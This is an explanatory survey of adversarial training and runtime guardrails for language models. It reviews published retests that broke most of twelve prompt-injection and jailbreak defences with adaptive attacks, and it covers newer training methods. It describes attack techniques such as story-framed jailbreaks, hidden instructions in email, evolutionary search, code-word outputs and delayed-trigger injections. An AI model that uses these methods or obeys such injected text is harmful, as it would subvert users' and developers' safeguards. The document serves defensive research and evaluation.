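# Keeping adversarial training and runtime guardrails for language models robust over time

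## Adversarial training, runtime guardrails and why both age

Large language models are programs that continue a text, and the companies that build them train them to follow instructions and refuse certain requests. An adversarial attack is an input designed to make a model behave in a way its developer or user did not intend. Some people write attacks to get material the model would otherwise refuse to provide, or to make someone else's assistant do what they want. Developers have two main defences. In adversarial training, they train the model on attacks so that it learns to resist them. Runtime guardrails are checks around the working model that screen its inputs, its outputs, or the steps in between.

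Adversarial training and runtime guardrails both become less effective over time. Attackers find new methods, developers replace models, and products gain tools and uses that nobody has tested. The defences also depend on each other, so a change to either the model or the guardrail can invalidate the evidence about the other. A developer who claims that a system is robust, meaning that attacks on it mostly fail, therefore has to keep updating the evidence for that claim.

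### Jailbreaks and indirect prompt injection

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who tries to get a model to produce content it is meant to refuse. Suppose a museum instructs its treasure-hunt chatbot never to reveal where the last clue is hidden. A visitor asks for a bedtime story in which a guard tells his grandson the hiding place, and the chatbot writes the story with the true location in it. Harmful jailbreaks work the same way. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey and benchmark of guardrails, describes jailbreaking as a search in which the attacker writes a prompt, checks whether the response meets the forbidden goal, then revises the prompt and tries again. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, because a single such strategy works on most of the forbidden questions in a domain.

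In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material that the model reads on the user's behalf. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise the day's email, and a message from a pizzeria contains an instruction in white type for any assistant reading it to recommend the pizzeria for lunch. The assistant follows the instruction and ends its summary with the recommendation. If the assistant can also send messages or make purchases, an attacker can use the same method to trigger those actions.

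*Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs* (Momcilovic, Balta and colleagues, 2024) defines attacks more broadly, as any input that may lead to unintended output, including input from a curious or careless user, because motive is often impossible to establish. The narrower definition, which requires intent, suits measurement better because testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of deliberate attempts (or of attack goals) that succeed under a stated budget.

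### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

The method is older than today's chatbots. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, worked with image classifiers, which tiny changes to a picture could fool, and wrote the training problem as one optimisation nested inside another. For a training set of n images it comes to this:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal{S}}\;L(\theta,\;x_i+\delta_i,\;y_i)$$

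Here θ stands for the model's weights, xᵢ for one of the images, and yᵢ for its correct label. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. δᵢ is the attacker's change to that image, and 𝒮 is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as those that shift each pixel by no more than a small amount.

The inner step, the attack, holds the weights fixed and searches for the permitted change that raises the loss most. The outer step then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. Because the weights have changed, the old attacks may no longer be the worst ones, so the search has to start again for the next batch.

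For images, the inner search is manageable. Pixel values can change by small amounts, so the program can compute which direction of change raises the loss, take a step that way, move the result back inside 𝒮 if it has left, and repeat. Mądry and colleagues restarted this procedure from many random points and found similar loss values each time, which suggested that they weren't missing a much stronger attack of the same type. Their best network for handwritten digits stayed above 89% accuracy under the strongest attacks they tried. On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, accuracy under attack was 46%.

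If the loss is small for every δ in 𝒮, no permitted attack works, but this implies nothing about attacks outside 𝒮.

The inner step, finding an attack, is much harder for text. A language model receives text as tokens, fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, which can't be changed by small amounts the way a pixel's brightness can. An attacker who can append twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 has about 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes to choose from. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) notes that Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a widely used program for finding such suffixes, needs hundreds of thousands of model evaluations to compute a single attack. Plain adversarial training would need that many evaluations for each example at each training step.

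The loss changes too. With images, any wrong label will do for the attacker. An attack on a language model aims at a particular harmful answer ŷ to a harmful request x, and the developer wants a safe answer y instead. Xhonneux and colleagues give the training objective, which goes back to Mazeika and colleagues, in this form:

$$\min_{\theta}\; -\mathbb{E}\left[\log f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)-\log f_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x+\delta)\right]-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_u}\left[\log f_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

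The symbol 𝔼 denotes an average over the training examples. The first bracket makes the safe answer more likely and the harmful one less likely while the model is under attack. The last term trains the model on ordinary questions from a separate set, 𝒟ᵤ. Mazeika and colleagues found this term necessary because a model trained only to refuse can end up refusing everything.

Xhonneux and colleagues reduced the computation needed for the search by attacking token embeddings instead of text. An embedding is the list of numbers a model converts each token into before doing anything else with it. Their attacker may shift each token's embedding by at most a small distance ε, and ten gradient steps are enough to find a damaging shift. By their count, one attack took about 128 times fewer passes through the model than in R2D2, the method of Mazeika and colleagues, and the whole training took 299 times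 fewer. After this training, the models, which had 2 to 7 billion parameters, also resisted attacks written in ordinary tokens much better, though the robustness tests covered only 40 harmful requests. Casper and colleagues proposed a related variant, latent adversarial training, which perturbs the activations in the hidden layers, the numbers a model computes between input and output.

It isn't obvious that this should work, since a shifted embedding usually corresponds to no text that anyone could type. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reports that researchers had blamed this mismatch for the limited success of earlier embedding methods. Fu and Wang (2026) give a partial answer in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*. They proved, for a much simplified transformer solving linear regression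 problems, that training against larger shifts in the embeddings tightens the bound on error when someone attacks the actual inputs. That setting is far from a chatbot, but their experiments on six real models support a training method they derived from the theory. They still describe adversarial training in general as effective but costly.

Adversarial training can also cause unnecessary refusals. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that earlier tests had used the standard chat formatting for harmful requests but not when measuring usefulness. When they used it for both, as a real product would, the model trained with R2D2 often refused harmless requests.

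### What guardrails check

*Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) defines a guardrail as an algorithm that takes in objects such as a model's inputs and outputs and decides whether and how to act on them to reduce risk. Momcilovic and colleagues also count adversarial training as a guardrail, inside the model. Here, "runtime guardrail" refers only to checks outside the model's trained behaviour, including checks on actions, such as asking the user to confirm before an assistant sends an email.

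An input filter checks the prompt before the model processes it. This can stop an attack before the model spends compute on an answer, but the filter can only predict what the answer would have been. An output filter checks the answer itself, but only after the model has generated it. When Wang and colleagues ran the same detector in both positions, checking outputs always added more delay.

Attackers can get past filters that check only the prompt or only the answer. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe attackers who scattered pieces of a request through harmless material to make the input look innocent, or had the model answer in agreed code words to disguise the output. Their company, Anthropic, responded with an exchange classifier, a language model that reads the answer as it appears, together with the prompt that produced it. This makes code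 words easier to recognise, because the classifier also sees the message that set them up.

A probe is a small classifier that takes the model's hidden activations, rather than text, as its input. The simplest kind multiplies each token's activation vector by a fixed list of weights and averages the results to give one score for the prompt. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that the model has already computed these activations, so the probe adds almost nothing to the running cost, whereas a second language model as capable as the first could double it. They put the cost of their probe at less than a ten-thousandth of a language-model monitor's.

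Developers can combine a probe and a classifier in a cascade, where the probe scores every case and passes only the doubtful ones to the classifier, which needs more compute. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found that cascades beat either component alone across a range of compute budgets. The best cascade only matched the strongest language-model classifier, but it used a fraction of the compute. Kramár and colleagues found that passing about 8% of prompts to a language model brought the error below that of either component alone, though the error bars were wide.

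Most of these checks produce a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which the system blocks an exchange. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless exchanges, which raises the false refusal rate. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold with the lowest weighted error, giving a weight of 50 to flagging ordinary harmless traffic, 5 to missing an attack, and 2 to flagging a harmless security question that resembles an attack. At that threshold, their selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts and 6.7% of the harmless security questions. It missed 8.6% of short, plain attacks and 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories. A guardrail's error rate therefore means little without a description of the traffic used to measure it.

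Guardrails are quicker to change than adversarial training. A team can move a threshold in minutes and refit a small probe without changing the model, while a new round of adversarial training requires a training run and then retesting everything the model does. Updating a guardrail can still be expensive. Training a probe directly on very long prompts cost Kramár and colleagues 22 times as much as training it on short ones. A firm that builds its product on somebody else's model usually cannot retrain it, and if the firm sees only inputs and outputs, it cannot run a probe either, so it is left with text filters and limits on actions. The advantage of adversarial training is that its effects are stored in the model's weights, so it still works in a copy that runs without guardrails, and it adds no delay to an answer.

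### How two imperfect defences combine

With a guardrail in place, as Wang and colleagues define it, a jailbreak succeeds only if the guardrail lets the exchange through and the model still produces the harmful content. Take an invented system in which the model yields to 5% of attacks and the guardrail misses 5%. The share of attacks that beat both is

$$P(\text{both fail}) = P(\text{guardrail misses})\times P(\text{model yields}\mid\text{guardrail misses})$$

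If the two failures are independent, the second factor is 5% and the joint rate is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. If the same attacks fool both the model and the guardrail, the second factor is 100% and the joint rate is 5%, so the second defence adds nothing. Testing the model and the guardrail separately cannot distinguish these cases, because each would have a 5% failure rate in both.

A patient attacker can still pose a high risk when the success rate per attempt is low. At a joint rate of 0.25%, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent tries succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.9975¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 92%. At a joint rate of 5%, the same attacker would need only about 49 tries for the same odds. Real tries aren't independent, so the odds are lower for someone who resends near copies of one failed prompt and higher for someone who learns from each refusal.

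A guardrail with a false refusal rate of 0.1% would block 10,000 of 10 million harmless exchanges. If 1,000 attacks arrived in the same period and the guardrail caught 950, fewer than one in eleven of the blocked exchanges would be an attack.

The benchmark by Wang and colleagues can be used to check the independence assumption. They ran nine attacks against Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, without a guardrail and then behind various guardrails. The figures below are for GuardReasoner checking inputs, which had the lowest average attack success rate of the guardrails. The last column and the row for eight attacks are calculated from the published figures.

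| | Model alone yields | Guardrail misses | Both fail | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine attacks | 23.7% | 28.0% | 13.5% | 6.6% |
| X-Teaming only | 91.0% | 96.0% | 92.0% | 87.4% |
| The other eight | 15.2% | 19.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% |

Across all nine attacks, the system failed twice as often as it would have if the two defences failed independently. Nearly all of the excess comes from X-Teaming, in which several language models plan a conversation over many turns and revise the plan along the way. X-Teaming beat both defences almost every time. On the other attacks, the two defences failed together only slightly more often than independence would predict. The comparison is rough because three of the nine attacks, including X-Teaming, adapt to the system they face, so the model alone and the guarded model did not receive identical prompts. Still, it shows how one strong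 attack can remove most of the benefit of a second layer, even if that layer works as well as before against weaker attacks.

### Why the evidence goes out of date

Every number in the last few paragraphs depends on the set of attacks, model, use and threshold for which it was measured, and any of these can change.

New attacks are the obvious cause. The same benchmark includes a perplexity filter, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model to catch the gibberish suffixes that automatic search tends to produce. It flagged 38% of the prompts with such suffixes and none of the prompts from the eight other attacks. Its designers had fitted it to one form of attack, so attackers can avoid it by writing readable English. The most capable models show a similar pattern. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from the Italian Institute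 of Artificial Intelligence, tested three Anthropic models with four families of automated attack and 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed disguises almost never worked any more. Most of the successes came from attacks that adapt as they go, which a test against a fixed list of known attacks would miss.

Developers also retrain models, and the same red-team study found that robustness did not rise steadily from one version to the next. One possible reason is catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier learning during new training. Dong and colleagues cite this as a weakness of adversarial training for language models. Momcilovic and colleagues limit their argument for robustness to models that nobody trains further. They write that after continued training, any reasoning about what the guardrails cover "would require new evidence".

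New tools and uses can break a defence without any clever attack. Kramár and colleagues trained and calibrated probes on short prompts, then tested them on prompts of several hundred thousand tokens, the length of a large codebase. One standard design, which had missed 10% of short attacks, missed 88% of the long ones. Another caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. The thresholds had stayed the same while the scores fell for the first design and rose for the second. Changing how the scores of individual tokens were combined fixed most of this, but only after someone had thought to test long prompts. Memory, browsing and access to a user's accounts raise the same problem, and Momcilovic and colleagues expect opportunities for attack to grow as applications become more extensible.

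Threshold changes are the easiest to overlook because the model and the classifier both stay the same. Suppose a team responds to user complaints by adjusting the threshold to halve the false refusal rate from 0.1% to 0.05%. The team knows that it will block about 5,000 fewer harmless exchanges in every 10 million, but it has to rerun the attacks to learn how many more get through. An attack success rate measured at the old threshold no longer describes the system. All this is hard to track because knowledge about a system is scattered across logs, code, papers and test scores (heterogeneous knowledge), and engineers never wrote some of it down (tacit knowledge).

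### How each defence changes the other

When developers retrain a model, they also change the data its guardrails work from. The effect is most direct for probes. A probe is a list of weights fitted to one model's activations, and retraining alters the activations that a given prompt produces. Suppose a guardrail blocks prompts that its probe scores above 2.0. After retraining, an attack that used to score 2.3 might score 1.8 and pass, while a harmless prompt that used to score 1.9 might score 2.1 and be blocked. Refitting the probe on the new activations takes little compute, but the new probe needs its own tests. Kramár and colleagues found that even probes with the same design and training data varied in accuracy with the random seed, so much that they trained 100 of each design and kept the best.

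Output filters and exchange classifiers read text, so they should be less sensitive to retraining, but they too were trained on examples of how some model answers. A retrained model may explain at length where the old one refused in a sentence, or fall for attacks that produce a style of harmful answer that was rare in the classifier's training data. An input filter classifies the same prompt the same way whatever model it protects. Its value to the system can still change, because retraining alters which attacks the model withstands, and therefore how much the model's failures overlap with the filter's. In the invented system above, retraining could leave both failure rates at 5% and still move the joint rate anywhere between 0 and 5%.

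It is unclear how much this matters for text classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues compared two classifier systems guarding different Claude models. They judged that the difference between the models hardly affected the comparison, because earlier work had found that the whole system's robustness depended mainly on the classifier. If that holds generally, a good external classifier may outlast several models. The case for strong coupling in this direction rests on how the parts work, and measuring the coupling would require an experiment that retrains a model under a fixed guardrail.

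In the other direction, a guardrail determines which attacks the model meets. In terms of the min-max formula, the inner search over all of 𝒮 is too wide for a guarded model. The attacks that can do damage are those in 𝒮 that the guardrail also allows:

$$\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S},\; G_\tau(x+\delta)\,=\,\text{allow}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)$$

where G is an input filter and τ its threshold. A developer who trains on every known attack spends effort, and probably some false refusals, on prompts that would never have reached the model. Training only on the attacks that get through puts the effort where the second factor of the joint failure rate is decided. It also ties the model to that one guardrail at that one setting. Raise τ, or ship the same weights in a product without the filter, and prompts arrive that the training left out.

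A guardrail also limits what developers learn about the model. When an input filter blocks an attack, the model never answers it, so the logs don't show whether the model would have resisted. Over time, the record of the model's behaviour under attack fills with the unusual cases that got past the filter, and the team's knowledge of how the model handles ordinary attacks becomes outdated. The team can correct for this by replaying blocked attacks against the model without the guardrail, though this takes extra computation and the outputs need careful handling. Dong and colleagues saw no clear division of responsibility for robustness between the model and the guardrail, and they wanted both to serve a joint set of objectives. In practice, that means retesting the two together after either one changes.

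## Twelve published defences retested by attackers who adapt

Retesting a system after each change is useful only if the test attacks resemble what an attacker would try next. Researchers who publish a defence for a language model usually run a static evaluation, in which they try a fixed set of known attacks and report how many succeed. But a real attacker who fails will change the attack. Testers can imitate this with adaptive attacks, which they redesign in response to the defence under test.

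In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested twelve published defences against attackers who adapt. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. For most of the defences, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. In the retest, attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

### Why testers assume an attacker who knows the defence

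Since Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote about military ciphers in 1883, cryptographers have judged a cipher on the assumption that the enemy knows how it works. Designs leak, and a defence that depends on the attacker's ignorance then stops working. Nasr and colleagues apply the same rule to language models. They also let the attacker use a large amount of computation, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be beaten at all, not how much computation it would take.

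Defences for image classifiers had already failed in the same way. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramer, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated 13 defences recently published at leading conferences, even though the designers had tried adaptive attacks of their own. Complicated defences often depend on a few important components, and a simple attack on those components was often enough. No single attack strategy would have beaten all 13, so Tramer and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated and that testers will always have to tailor them to the defence.

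A short program finds attacks on image models far more reliably than a person can. Automated search is much harder for text, and Nasr and colleagues think this is why researchers resorted to testing defences with lists of old prompts, or with general-purpose attack programs given little computing power. They think language-model defences are tested less well than image defences were ten years earlier.

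### Four ways to search for an attack

Every attack in the study repeatedly proposes candidates, scores how the defended system responds to them, and uses the best candidates to propose better ones.

A gradient-based attack uses the target model's weights to estimate which token changes would make the wanted output more likely. A reinforcement-learning attack adjusts the weights of a second language model so that it writes more attacks like those that scored well. In an evolutionary search, a language model with fixed weights rewrites attacks from a pool of promising ones, using feedback from earlier attempts. Human attackers read the target model's response, work out what went wrong and write a new attempt.

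Evolutionary search was the main method for indirect prompt injection. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote eight variants at a time, and a second language model graded each result from 1 to 10, because a simple "failed" would not show which attempts came closer to succeeding. Each scenario allowed up to 800 queries to the defended system. For the reinforcement-learning attacks, the attacking model also received the methods section of the paper that described the defence. This automated some of the tailoring that Tramer and colleagues had thought impossible to automate.

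For the human attacks, Nasr and colleagues ran an online contest with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. The challenges came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an assistant with tools such as email and a calendar carries out a user's task while reading material that an attacker has altered. Participants beat every challenge. They could watch the assistant's reasoning and tool calls, but nobody told them which model it was or whether a defence was running.

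People and the evolutionary search both attempted 29 of the scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours people, because up to several hundred of them worked on a scenario and the search had only one run. Only three participants attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two.

### Results by type of defence

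Prompting defences add wording to the prompt. Spotlighting marks the untrusted text so that the model can recognise it and ignore any instructions in it, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after that text. Fixed attacks on AgentDojo succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but the evolutionary search raised this to above 95% for both defences. Results varied widely with the underlying model. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attacks got past Spotlighting 28% of the time, and with GPT-5 Mini the search reached only 47%. RPO, a jailbreak defence whose designers used an optimiser to choose the protective wording, failed against 98% of reinforcement-learning attacks and 96% of gradient-based ones.

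Three of the twelve defences rely on adversarial training. Circuit Breakers, which targets jailbreaks, failed against every reinforcement-learning attack on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. StruQ puts untrusted data in a separate channel and trains the model to ignore instructions there, but the same kind of attack made the model print the attacker's chosen phrase in every case tested. MetaSecAlign, a later defence from some of the same researchers, had a published attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, but the evolutionary search reached 96%.

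The way these models were trained explains much of the result. To build the training attacks for *Meta SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) took an ordinary instruction with some accompanying text, picked a second instruction at random from the same dataset, and inserted it at the beginning or end of the text. In a tenth of the examples, they disguised it as part of an earlier exchange. This training included the outer step of the min-max formula but not the inner maximisation, which would have searched for the most damaging injection. The model therefore learned to resist typical injections, but the testers searched for the worst ones. Nasr and colleagues compare this with image classifiers, where training on attacks computed in advance also failed. Image classifiers became meaningfully robust only when training searched for new attacks as the model changed, and only against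 the kind of attack it searched for.

Four of the defences are filters: Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. When they guarded Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search beat PIGuard in 71% of scenarios and each of the others in at least 90%. The testers helped the search by giving it each filter's verdict and confidence score, which a real product might not reveal. Many of the successful injections read like routine office notes about a new policy or a required check. A filter strict enough to block them would also block a lot of harmless mail, and some of the filters already interfered with ordinary work. Gemini completed 74% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks unguarded and 39% behind either Protect AI or PIGuard.

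The last two defences depend on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats a failure to repeat it as a sign of an injection. Reinforcement learning produced text that passed this check and still made the working model switch to the attacker's task, with over 80% accuracy. MELON runs the assistant a second time with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary, and flags the text if the same tool calls appear in both runs. The search succeeded in 76% of scenarios with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B when the attacker had no information about MELON. Once the attacker knew the design, the search found injections that took effect only in the real run, and the success rate rose to 95%.

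### Adversarial training behind a guardrail

Nasr and colleagues mostly tested each defence alone, but they also ran the evolutionary search against MetaSecAlign combined with each of seven outside defences. The 70-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign is Llama 3.3 70B after adversarial training, so comparing the two models under the same outside defence shows what the training adds. "Tries" is the median number of queries before the first success, leaving out scenarios where the search never succeeded.

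| Outside defence | Llama, fixed attack | Llama, adaptive | Tries | MetaSecAlign, fixed attack | MetaSecAlign, adaptive | Tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 100% | 14 | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 1% | 99% | 37 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 25% | 100% | 17 | 4% | 99% | 37 |
| Protect AI | 31% | 94% | 22 | 6% | 94% | 61 |
| PromptGuard | 35% | 99% | 22 | 4% | 95% | 53.5 |
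| Model Armor | 33% | 82% | 22 | 4% | 82% | 70 |
| PIGuard | 1% | 61% | 45 | 0% | 64% | 93 |
| MELON | 23% | 95% | 13 | 0% | 84% | 77 |

The combinations did very well against the fixed attack, and two of them blocked it every time. Under adaptive attack, the training lowered the success rate by 11 points when combined with MELON and by 4 points or less with the other defences. With PIGuard, the rate was 3 points higher with the training than without it, but that difference means very little on about 80 scenarios. However, the training did make a successful attack take two to six times as many tries.

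Two defences can also look almost independent on a fixed list of attacks because few attacks on the list beat both. An adaptive attacker searches for inputs that beat both, so the joint failure rate measured on the list can understate how often such an attacker would succeed.

Nasr and colleagues write that stacking several filters didn't solve the problem either, but they give figures for only one outside defence at a time. They also left out designs in which the assistant plans its steps before it reads anything untrusted. An injection could not have succeeded against such a design in most of the chosen scenarios, but these designs suit only tasks whose steps don't depend on what the assistant reads. The finding that twelve defences were broken therefore applies to prompts, trained models and detectors, but not to every way of limiting what an assistant can do.

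### What a low score is worth

With no added defence, GPT-5 Mini resisted all of the fixed attacks on AgentDojo. The evolutionary search then succeeded in 75% of the scenarios. The earlier attack success rate of zero was accurate, but only for a list of old attacks. Such a score becomes outdated once attackers move beyond the list, even if the model, guardrail and threshold stay the same. Adding the new attacks to the training data brings the measured success rate back down, but it may not improve protection, because the next attacker will use different ones. Nasr and colleagues point out that failing to break a defence in a test never proves it robust.

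Because the attackers had an unrestricted budget, these rates show what a determined attacker can do, and a product may face mostly careless ones. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful for blocking unsophisticated attempts. The number of tries can matter too, since someone who has to send a new email for each attempt has more to lose from failing 37 times than someone running a program on a test bench. In the only contest scenario where people faced MELON, it cut the share of successful submissions against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 11.1% to 0.4%.

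The figures can't be used to rank the defences, because each defence had its own benchmark and the testers chose whichever attack seemed most likely to work. The 100% against Circuit Breakers is for harmful requests, for example, while the 71% against PIGuard is for office tasks. Against StruQ, the attacking model also raised its automatic score by repeating a string many times, which showed nothing about the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked the successful attacks by hand, and anyone who automates such tests would need to do the same.

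### The designers' reply and the retests of 2026

Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues cite the retest in the revised version of their MetaSecAlign paper and write that their model, like all existing defences, is "still vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks". In a simple test of their own, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an attack with full access to the weights, had already succeeded against the 70-billion-parameter model 47.3% of the time, compared with 0.5% for fixed attacks.

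Because its weights are public, MetaSecAlign became a common target in 2026. *PISmith* (2026) describes an attacking model that trained on only 100 examples. Against the smaller version of MetaSecAlign, its average success rate across 13 benchmarks was 100% when it had ten tries at each case. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents developed new gradient-based attack algorithms using unrelated models. The best one succeeded 100% of the time against the larger version without further development, compared with 82% for the strongest older method after tuning.

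Other tests found weaknesses that took much less effort to exploit. In *LocalAlign* (2026), unoptimised attacks succeeded more than 40% of the time on two sets of questions about documents, a different kind of material from the training data. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) covers injections that stay inactive until a later user message triggers them. MetaSecAlign stopped every immediate injection, but 11.8% of the delayed ones succeeded. By the time these took effect, the malicious text was part of the conversation history and the new message came from the trusted user. The training examples had all been single exchanges.

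A test described as "adaptive" can still be weak. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) introduces a newer defence and compares it with MetaSecAlign under six adaptive attacks. The attacks succeeded only 5% of the time against MetaSecAlign on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which seems to contradict the results above. But the published differences imply that the same attacks succeeded only about 14% of the time on that model with no defence. The low rate may be partly because a small model fails at the attacker's task just as it fails at the user's. Either way, the success rate on the undefended model is the first thing to check in such a paper, because blocking attacks that rarely work is weak evidence for a defence.

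Some checks outside the model have held up better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used an adaptive attacker against nine configurations meant to protect embedded secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Ordinary code that checked each answer before delivery let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Code can detect a known secret much more easily than harmful advice or an unwanted purchase, so the result probably doesn't extend far beyond tasks like protecting secrets.

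### Training on stronger attacks

Sizhe Chen and David Wagner, two of the designers of StruQ and MetaSecAlign, tried again with a team that included Chawin Sitawarin, who had run the evolutionary search in the 2025 study. Their paper *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) traces MetaSecAlign's failure to two faults in its training.

One problem is that the training attacks were weak. For each training example, the researchers now have a language model propose eight injections, test them against the current state of the model in training, and keep the best. They repeat this 30 times, for 240 attempts in all. This restores the inner step of the min-max problem. The process took 18 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors for a model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers also tried the less compute-intensive method of shifting token embeddings, which had helped Xhonneux and colleagues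 against jailbreaks, but found it ineffective here.

The other fault is in the loss. Both versions of the training can be written in one formula:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x_{\text{inj}})}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x_{\text{inj}})}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{undef}}(y_w\mid x_{\text{ref}})}{\pi_{\text{undef}}(y_l\mid x_{\text{ref}})}\right]\right)$$

Here y_w is the answer to the user's request, and y_l is the answer to the injected instruction. π_θ is the probability that the model being trained gives an answer, and π_undef is the same probability for the original, undefended model. x_inj is the input containing the injection, β is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as y_w becomes more likely relative to y_l than it was in the original model.

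In MetaSecAlign, x_ref is the injected input, so the trained model only has to do better than the original model does when fooled by the injection. In SecPO, x_ref is the clean input, so the trained model is compared with the original model's behaviour when there is no attack. In an invented example with β = 0.1, the value Chen and his co-authors used, the original model favours the injected answer by 20 on the log scale when it reads the injection and the proper answer by 20 when it doesn't. A half-trained model that favours neither answer then gets a bracket of +20 under MetaSecAlign's loss and −20 under SecPO's. The push towards the proper answer is proportional to σ(−2) under MetaSecAlign and σ(2) under SecPO, which makes it about seven times as strong under SecPO. SecPO's loss therefore keeps training the model on the examples where the original model was easiest to fool.

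On the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the evolutionary search with 800 attempts per example succeeded 89.1% of the time against the old recipe, 29.2% after training on stronger attacks, and 12.3% after changing the loss as well. The model did about as well on ordinary tasks as before. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate against a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 78.8% with the old recipe to 8.8% with the new one. In these runs the assistant also used Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after untrusted text, so the result reflects both defences.

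To save computation, Chen, Peng and colleagues trained Qwen on the attacks they had already found against Llama instead of searching for new ones. The training still carried over to attack methods it had not included. On a test of instruction-following, attacks succeeded 60.9% of the time after training on the saved attacks with the old loss, compared with 13.3% with the new loss. So a stored collection of attacks may stay useful for longer than the 2025 study suggested, provided that the attacks are strong and the training uses them well.

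The designers ran these tests themselves and published the results in October 2026, so outside attackers have had little time to respond. The method also assumes that the assistant can identify untrusted text. The seven attacks that still succeeded on AgentDojo tended to present the unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task, and Chen and his co-authors expect future attacks to rely more on this kind of persuasion. They have also released a cheaper version of the evolutionary search. Running it against 80 AgentDojo scenarios, with up to 800 attempts at each, costs less than $200, so even a small team could afford to repeat the test whenever it changes the model or a guardrail.

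## NIST's argument that no fixed set of guardrails is enough

Nasr and colleagues broke twelve particular defences. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) claims to prove, by extending Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem from mathematics to guardrails, that no defence can withstand every prompt. Apostol Vassilev is a senior scientist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards. The magazine IEEE Security & Privacy published his paper in May 2026, and in June NIST presented the proof as a reason to keep monitoring and updating AI systems after release.

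NIST's advice is sensible, but it doesn't follow from Vassilev's proof. The theorem is about the lengths of computer programs, and it can hold even for a system whose guardrail blocks every forbidden prompt. A cryptographic result from 2025 comes closer to showing a real limit on filters, though it leads to different advice.

### A policy, a forbidden set and a checker

In Vassilev's setting, an organisation has a policy, Π, on what users may ask its AI system, and Γ_Π is the set of prompts the policy forbids. In the ideal version of the argument, prompts can have any length and the system has unlimited computing power. The system is aligned if it processes acceptable prompts and blocks the others, and secure if attackers can't force it to do otherwise.

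Vassilev represents the guardrails as a checker, C(T, p). It takes a statement T and a proposed proof p, and returns 1 only if T is true and p is a proof of T that the checker can verify. For example, T could be "the policy forbids prompt x", and p could be the reasoning that shows this. He uses "guardrail" broadly, to include training-data cleaning and network-level protections as well as filters.

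Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent, finite set of mathematical rules rich enough for arithmetic can prove every true statement about it. Vassilev follows Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version, which is based on the lengths of computer programs.

### The proof step by step

Vassilev first shows that the set of forbidden prompts is infinite. If it were finite, it would contain a longest prompt. But an attacker could put a question about the weather in front of that prompt, with an instruction to ignore the question. This would create a longer prompt with the same forbidden request, which is a contradiction.

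Next, he chooses a statement about a forbidden prompt x and a whole number n: "every algorithm that outputs x is of length > n." An algorithm here is a computer program, with its length measured in bits. A short program can output a prompt that repeats one word a million times, because it needs only the word and the count. A prompt without any pattern has no program much shorter than the prompt itself. Fewer than 2ⁿ⁺¹ programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since the forbidden set is infinite, the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.

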